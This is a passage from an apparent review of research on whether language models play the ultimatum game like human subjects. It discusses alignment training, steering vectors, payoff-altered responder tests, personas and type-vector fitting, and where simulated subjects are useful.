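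Araujo and Uhlig suspect alignment training instead. Consistent with this, all six of their models offered more on average than they said they would accept, and Gemma-7B combined near-equal offers with very low demands. A model trained to accommodate others might behave this way, but so might a purely calculating player who accepts any positive amount as a responder and fears rejection as a proposer. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't compare the same model before and after alignment training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) makes that kind of comparison and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. But players in its bargaining game can make counteroffers over many rounds, so the result may not apply to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

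### Changing the offer from the inside

Another approach is to look for the source of generosity inside the model and try to change it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They first gave it two dictator game prompts that differed in one word, describing the player as either "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away 49.1 percent with the generous prompt, 22.1 percent with the selfish one, and 46.4 percent with neither word, so its default was already close to its generous behavior.

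The researchers then compared the model's internal activity under the two prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable idea. They selected 2,048 features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish versions across nine pairs of prompts. Some features promoted words such as "split" and "equal", and others promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal".

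To test whether the features affected the decision, Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but replaced some of the features' activity with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. The most influential group was 328 features that were relatively more active in tasks requiring step-by-step reasoning. Replacing their values cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, while replacing the values of 328 randomly chosen features from the remainder cut it by only 0.6 points.

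They also combined the differences into a single adjustment, called a steering vector, which they could add to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. The effect carried over to the ultimatum game, where steering towards generosity raised both the model's offers and its minimum acceptable offers, and steering towards selfishness lowered both. The paper shows these results only in a graph.

The higher threshold is surprising if the vector represents altruism. An altruistic responder should be more willing to accept a low offer, because refusing also takes money from the proposer. A preference for equal shares would explain both effects better. A simpler possibility is that the vector pushes answers towards numbers such as 50, which is among the words that some of the features promote. Zhang and colleagues checked for a general effect on numbers with three short arithmetic puzzles and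 found almost no change. But the puzzles have correct answers, so they are probably harder to shift than an open choice between 0 and 100. Asking the steered model to accept or reject specific offers would be a better test, since it would not have to produce a number.

The experiment shows that these features can change the model's decisions, but not which stage of training created them, because it used only a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions. Repeating the procedure on the version from before that training would show whether the features were already there.

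## Tests of models as stand-ins for human subjects, 2024 to 2026

A model that replaces human subjects has to behave as people would in situations that researchers have not yet tested on people. Rejecting an offer as a person might in the standard game is weak evidence of this. The model may have something like a preference for equal shares, may be repeating a threshold from published experiments, or may not be responding to the offer at all. One way to distinguish these explanations is to change the payoffs so that the published answer is no longer the profitable one. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai did not do this for the ultimatum game.

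### Paying the responder to refuse

Raad Bin Tareaf changed the payoff for rejecting an offer in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, which introduces SILICA, a set of tests that compare models with published human results. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, played the responder and faced fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points out of 100. Each model played twenty games at each offer. A responder who rejected an offer received nothing under the usual rules and a guaranteed 40 points in the altered version.

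A responder who only wants points should accept an offer of 10 under the usual rules. In the altered version, rejecting earns the responder 40 points, so they should reject offers of 10 or 37 and accept 45, while an offer of exactly 40 makes no difference. A responder who repeats the human pattern of refusing less than about 30 would give the same answers in the altered game except on offers between about 30 and 40.

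In Bin Tareaf's original design, the models made the offers themselves, and seven of the nine never made an offer in that range. The fixed schedule solved this problem. Each threshold below is the highest offer that a model usually rejected, so the profitable threshold in the altered game is 37.

| Threshold when rejecting began to pay 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Was where the payoffs required | R1-Distill |
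| Moved part of the way | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Moved the wrong way | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral-7B (50 to 45) |
| Did not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, by elimination |
| Appeared for the first time, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Never existed | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B |

R1-Distill, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, was the only one trained to reason before answering. In the altered game, it rejected offers from 10 to 37 more than 95 percent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted everything in both versions, so it took 10 points when it could have had 40.

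Qwen2.5-14B shows that the standard game can be misleading. It was the only one of the twelve models whose average offer matched the human average of 40 percent, and its threshold of 33 under the usual rules also looked human, but it refused less when refusing became profitable.

### What an average rejection rate hides

Six of the nine offers are below 40. A model that rejects exactly those six and a model that rejects at random two times out of three both have a rejection rate of 67 percent, so the acceptance rate at each offer is needed to tell them apart.

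Counting profitable decisions doesn't fully solve the problem. In the altered game, a model that rejects every offer makes the profitable choice on at least six of the nine, or 67 percent, which beats the median model's 61 percent. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 rejected almost every offer under the usual rules, where accepting always pays. If the experiment had included only low offers, their refusals would have looked like a strong demand for fairness.

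### Memory or preference?

Bin Tareaf argues that a threshold is evidence of something like a preference only if it changes with the incentive, and that just one of the twelve models has such a threshold. He calls Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorized boundary. It accepted offers of 33 and 37 in the altered game, giving up 7 and 3 points, and its new threshold was close to the one usually reported for people.

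This standard fits a responder who cares only about points, but people care about other things too. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a responder who rejects in the altered game gets 40 while the proposer gets nothing, assuming that the proposer's side of the rules is unchanged. Being ahead by 40 has a cost, so rejecting is worth 40 − 40β. The responder accepts an offer of s points when

s − α(100 − 2s) ≥ 40 − 40β.

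A responder with α = 0 and β = 0.2 doesn't mind getting less than the proposer but slightly dislikes getting more. Such a responder accepts every offer under the usual rules. In the altered game, rejecting is worth 32 to them, so they reject 30 and accept 33, as Qwen3-32B did. Memory is also an awkward explanation for this model's choices, because a remembered human threshold should have appeared in the standard game, the game it comes from.

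Qwen2.5-7B also looks better by this measure. A responder with α = 1 and β = 0.25, both within the typical human range, rejects 33 and accepts 37 under the usual rules, and rejects 40 and accepts 45 in the altered game. This responder has the same two thresholds as the model. Even a pure points-maximizer would do no worse with a threshold of 40 than with 37, since accepting and rejecting 40 yield the same points. The label "part of the way" therefore seems too harsh, unless the model's answers were noisy around the threshold.

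This doesn't show that the two models have these preferences, because two adjustable weights can fit many pairs of thresholds. The weights can't fit a falling threshold, though, because as long as β is below 1, the guaranteed 40 makes rejecting more attractive and so raises the threshold. The results for Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral therefore count against a stable preference of this kind. The rising thresholds have several possible explanations. Data from people playing the altered game would help to choose between them, but SILICA's human benchmarks come from the standard game.

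The result for R1-Distill shows that a model can follow new payoffs, but not that it resembles people in doing so. The result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, which completed only part of the planned runs. Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' optional mode for deliberating before answering, and they might have set better thresholds with it on. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the study provides little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

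### Does better reasoning make play more human?

An earlier experiment had suggested that it doesn't. In *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-Like Decision Making*, Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024) compared decisions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 1,000 human decisions in each role. The human decisions came from MobLab, the teaching platform that also supplied the human data for Mei and colleagues. They simulated 1,000 players for each role and setting. The players divided 100 coins, which the prompt valued at $100 each.

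GPT-4 received one of three prompts. The first gave only instructions, the second added ten real human decisions as examples, and the third also gave a reason for each decision, written by the researchers. The researchers treated the three prompts as increasing levels of reasoning.

- With plain instructions, almost every GPT-4 proposer offered 50. Responders accepted more often as offers rose towards 50, but less often than people did, and they became less willing again when offers exceeded half.
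- With examples, most proposers offered 50 and some offered 40. Responders nearly always accepted offers above 20 and rejected offers of 10 or less.
- With examples and reasons, 40 became the most common offer at most temperature settings, followed by 45. Responders behaved much as they did with examples alone.

Kitadai and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning moved play towards the equilibrium and away from the human results. But the movement is limited. An offer of 40 is far from the minimum and close to the usual human average, and a selfish responder would not refuse 10 coins supposedly worth $1,000. The researchers also assumed the ranking of the prompts by reasoning ability without measuring it. The examples may have changed the answers just by giving GPT-4 something to copy.

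The models failed more clearly at reproducing the spread of human offers. Plain GPT-4 reproduced the most common human offer but almost none of the others, as it had when Mei and colleagues tested it. Adding real human decisions to the prompt still produced little more than two different offers. GPT-3.5's offers came closer to the human distribution as the temperature rose to 1.5, but moved away again at 2.

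Evidence from other tasks also links reasoning to less humanlike choices. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that models allowed to think before answering made more consistent choices and came closer to maximizing expected gains. GPT-5 mini's near-zero threshold fits this pattern. A company might want this behavior in a bargaining assistant, but it makes a model a worse stand-in for a human subject.

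### Giving the model a character

Another approach is to tell the model what kind of person it is. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, assigned each player greedy, fair or selfless beliefs. Before acting, some players reasoned step by step, while others considered their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. A control group did neither. Six models played 2,700 games, each with $10 to split.

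The paper reports that reasoning about beliefs and intentions brought play closer to "human norms" than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. These norms are standards the researchers chose using earlier literature, not a set of human decisions. A greedy proposer should keep at least 70 percent, a fair one 50 percent and a selfless one at most 30 percent. A player's score was its distance from the expected share or range. The score measures how closely a model acts out a description as the researchers expected, and doesn't test whether it matches the average, spread or individual choices of real people.

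The benefit of reasoning about the other player is also uncertain. When Yadav and colleagues reanalyzed the data to account for dependence between related games, most effects of the reasoning methods did not hold up, while the effects of the assigned beliefs largely did. Greedy and selfless players still fell short of the expected outcomes. Pairs of greedy players reached a deal 93.7 percent of the time, which suggests that at least one player often gave way.

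The rules also limit the comparison with people. A rejected offer led to another round, up to five in total, and both players lost the money only if the fifth offer was rejected. Refusing $2 in the first round was therefore a bargaining move and did not show a willingness to lose $2.

Personas based on real decisions may work better than one-word labels. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) built personas from data on individual people's behavior, which brought simulated play closer to human play, especially for responders. The improvement was in matching the behavior of the group, which is easier than predicting what a particular person will do.

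The persona assigned to a language model can change the norm its decisions follow. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) used decisions written by a language model to train a separate responder. When the model wrote as a "human", the trained responder rejected offers below 20 percent, and the proposer learned to offer $2 out of $10. When it wrote as someone who cared about fairness, the players settled near an equal split. The first result matches published human thresholds, but the language model may have learned them from those publications.

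### Inducing emotions and adjusting refusals

Researchers have also tried to reproduce the effects of emotion on human behavior. In experiments on people, sad responders rejected more unfair offers than responders in a neutral mood, and disgust also increased rejections. Tak and colleagues tested whether models do the same, using pies of $5 to $15 and every whole-dollar offer below half, for a total of 47 splits. They induced the emotions by describing them in the prompt or with a steering vector, the kind of internal adjustment that Zhang and colleagues used for generosity.

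Sadness and disgust increased rejections in most of the models, as they do in people. This doesn't show whether the average or spread of the models' rejections matched people's. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may explain the result, because the ultimatum game and its emotional effects are well known. This explanation is plausible because a prompt that says "you are sad" may cue the model to work out what sad people do. A steering vector avoids that cue but could still activate the same learned association. Repeating the test with a guaranteed payment for rejecting would show whether the emotion changes how the model weighs the offer or just makes it output "reject" more often.

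Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, adjusted the acceptance threshold directly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish accepted offers from rejected ones. They then turned the probe into a steering vector and applied it at different strengths.

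Without steering, the model began accepting offers above about 30 tokens out of 100. Steering set this threshold at chosen points between 30 and 60. A prompt telling the model to be altruistic lowered it to 10, while a prompt with worked examples moved it between about 10 and 40, depending on how many examples accepted. In this game, careful prompting controlled the threshold about as well as changing the model's internals.

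Fan and colleagues call acceptance "altruism", but a purely selfish responder would also accept every positive offer, so "acceptance control" is a better name for what they built. They did not set it to match human responders. A researcher could use it to reproduce the spread of human responses by giving each simulated player a real person's acceptance threshold, but those thresholds would then be inputs to the simulation, not predictions from it.

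### From an average to individual people

Matching an average is the easiest of these goals. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), simulated proposers with profiles drawn from a survey of people's values offered 41.0 out of 100 on average, and responders rejected low offers far more often than higher ones. Both results match the human pattern, but the average does not show whether the offers varied as people's do.

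Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, had GPT-4.1 play ten roles from classic games, including both roles in the ultimatum game. Each prompt included a type vector, which is a short list of trait scores, such as altruism 2 out of 5 and risk aversion 4 out of 5. The human data covered 78,657 people on MobLab. The team includes several of the researchers who had compared GPT-4 with people.

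For each role, they looked for the mixture of types whose choices came closest to the human distribution. If 60 percent of people offered 50 and 40 percent offered 30, for example, a good mixture would give those weights to types that made those offers. Without a type vector, GPT-4.1 usually gave only one or two answers. With risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust in the prompt, the mixtures largely overlapped with human choices in most roles. The proposer was an exception, because adding a fourth and fifth trait still made a noticeable difference. Fairness was the best single trait for responders.

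Weighting the prompts in this way can match the spread of human answers, but the researchers chose the weights using the same human data they were trying to match. Any set of prompts with sufficiently varied answers could fit in this way, whatever its traits meant. Jackson and colleagues therefore also tried irrelevant traits, including a preference for the color orange and the amount of milk a person takes in coffee. When they matched individual players, one irrelevant trait improved the fit considerably, but adding more soon stopped helping. With two or more traits, economic traits fitted better than irrelevant ones. The meaning of the traits seems to matter, but some of the improvement comes simply from making the model vary its answers.

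The more demanding individual test covered 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, and it required a single type for each person across all their roles. The median error fell from 28.8 percent of the range of possible choices without a type to 13.2 percent with one trait. For 448 people, about a quarter, no type came within 10 percent.

The researchers then left out one game at a time, chose each person's type from the other games, and predicted the missing choice. Averaged over all roles, the error was 11 percent larger than that of a conventional machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the missing game, compared with 43 percent larger for a randomly drawn human choice. This is better evidence for simulation than matching the average human choice, because the method had to predict decisions it had not been fitted to. The comparison somewhat favors the method,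 since it uses the best number of traits for each game. GPT-4.1's training data may also have included descriptions of all these games, so success here doesn't guarantee success in a new game.

### When are simulated subjects useful?

The case for simulated subjects is strongest when a mistake does little harm. Fan and colleagues point out that models cost less than human participants, are easy to access, and let researchers try out an experiment before running it with people. A pilot on a model might show that the instructions are ambiguous or that the planned range of offers is too narrow to show a threshold. The human experiment that follows can correct the model's errors. Using a pilot to decide which experiments to abandon is riskier, because a model that always offers half will show no effect of a treatment that would change human offers.

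Small choices in the setup can also affect how closely models match human behavior. *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) compared a single model playing both sides of a five-round ultimatum game with two separate agents playing one side each. According to a review, *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), the separate agents were consistent with human behavior 88 percent of the time and the single model 50 percent.

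The case for using models as stand-ins is much weaker when no human experiment will follow. Bin Tareaf concludes that the models he tested can support exploratory claims, such as a hypothesis about how people will begin an interaction, but not predictions of how it will develop or what a new institution will do. Discover Magazine's *How AI Systems Fail the Human Test* reports a similar warning from Yuan Gao and colleagues at Boston University, who tested models from several companies on the 11–20 game. In this game, each player asks for 11 to 20 points and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one point lower than the other player's. None of the models produced results similar to people's.

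Newer or larger models may do better on the 11–20 game, but they would not necessarily do better on other games. In SILICA, Qwen3-32B came closer than any other model to the human distribution in the 11–20 game, but it had no rejection threshold in the ordinary ultimatum game.
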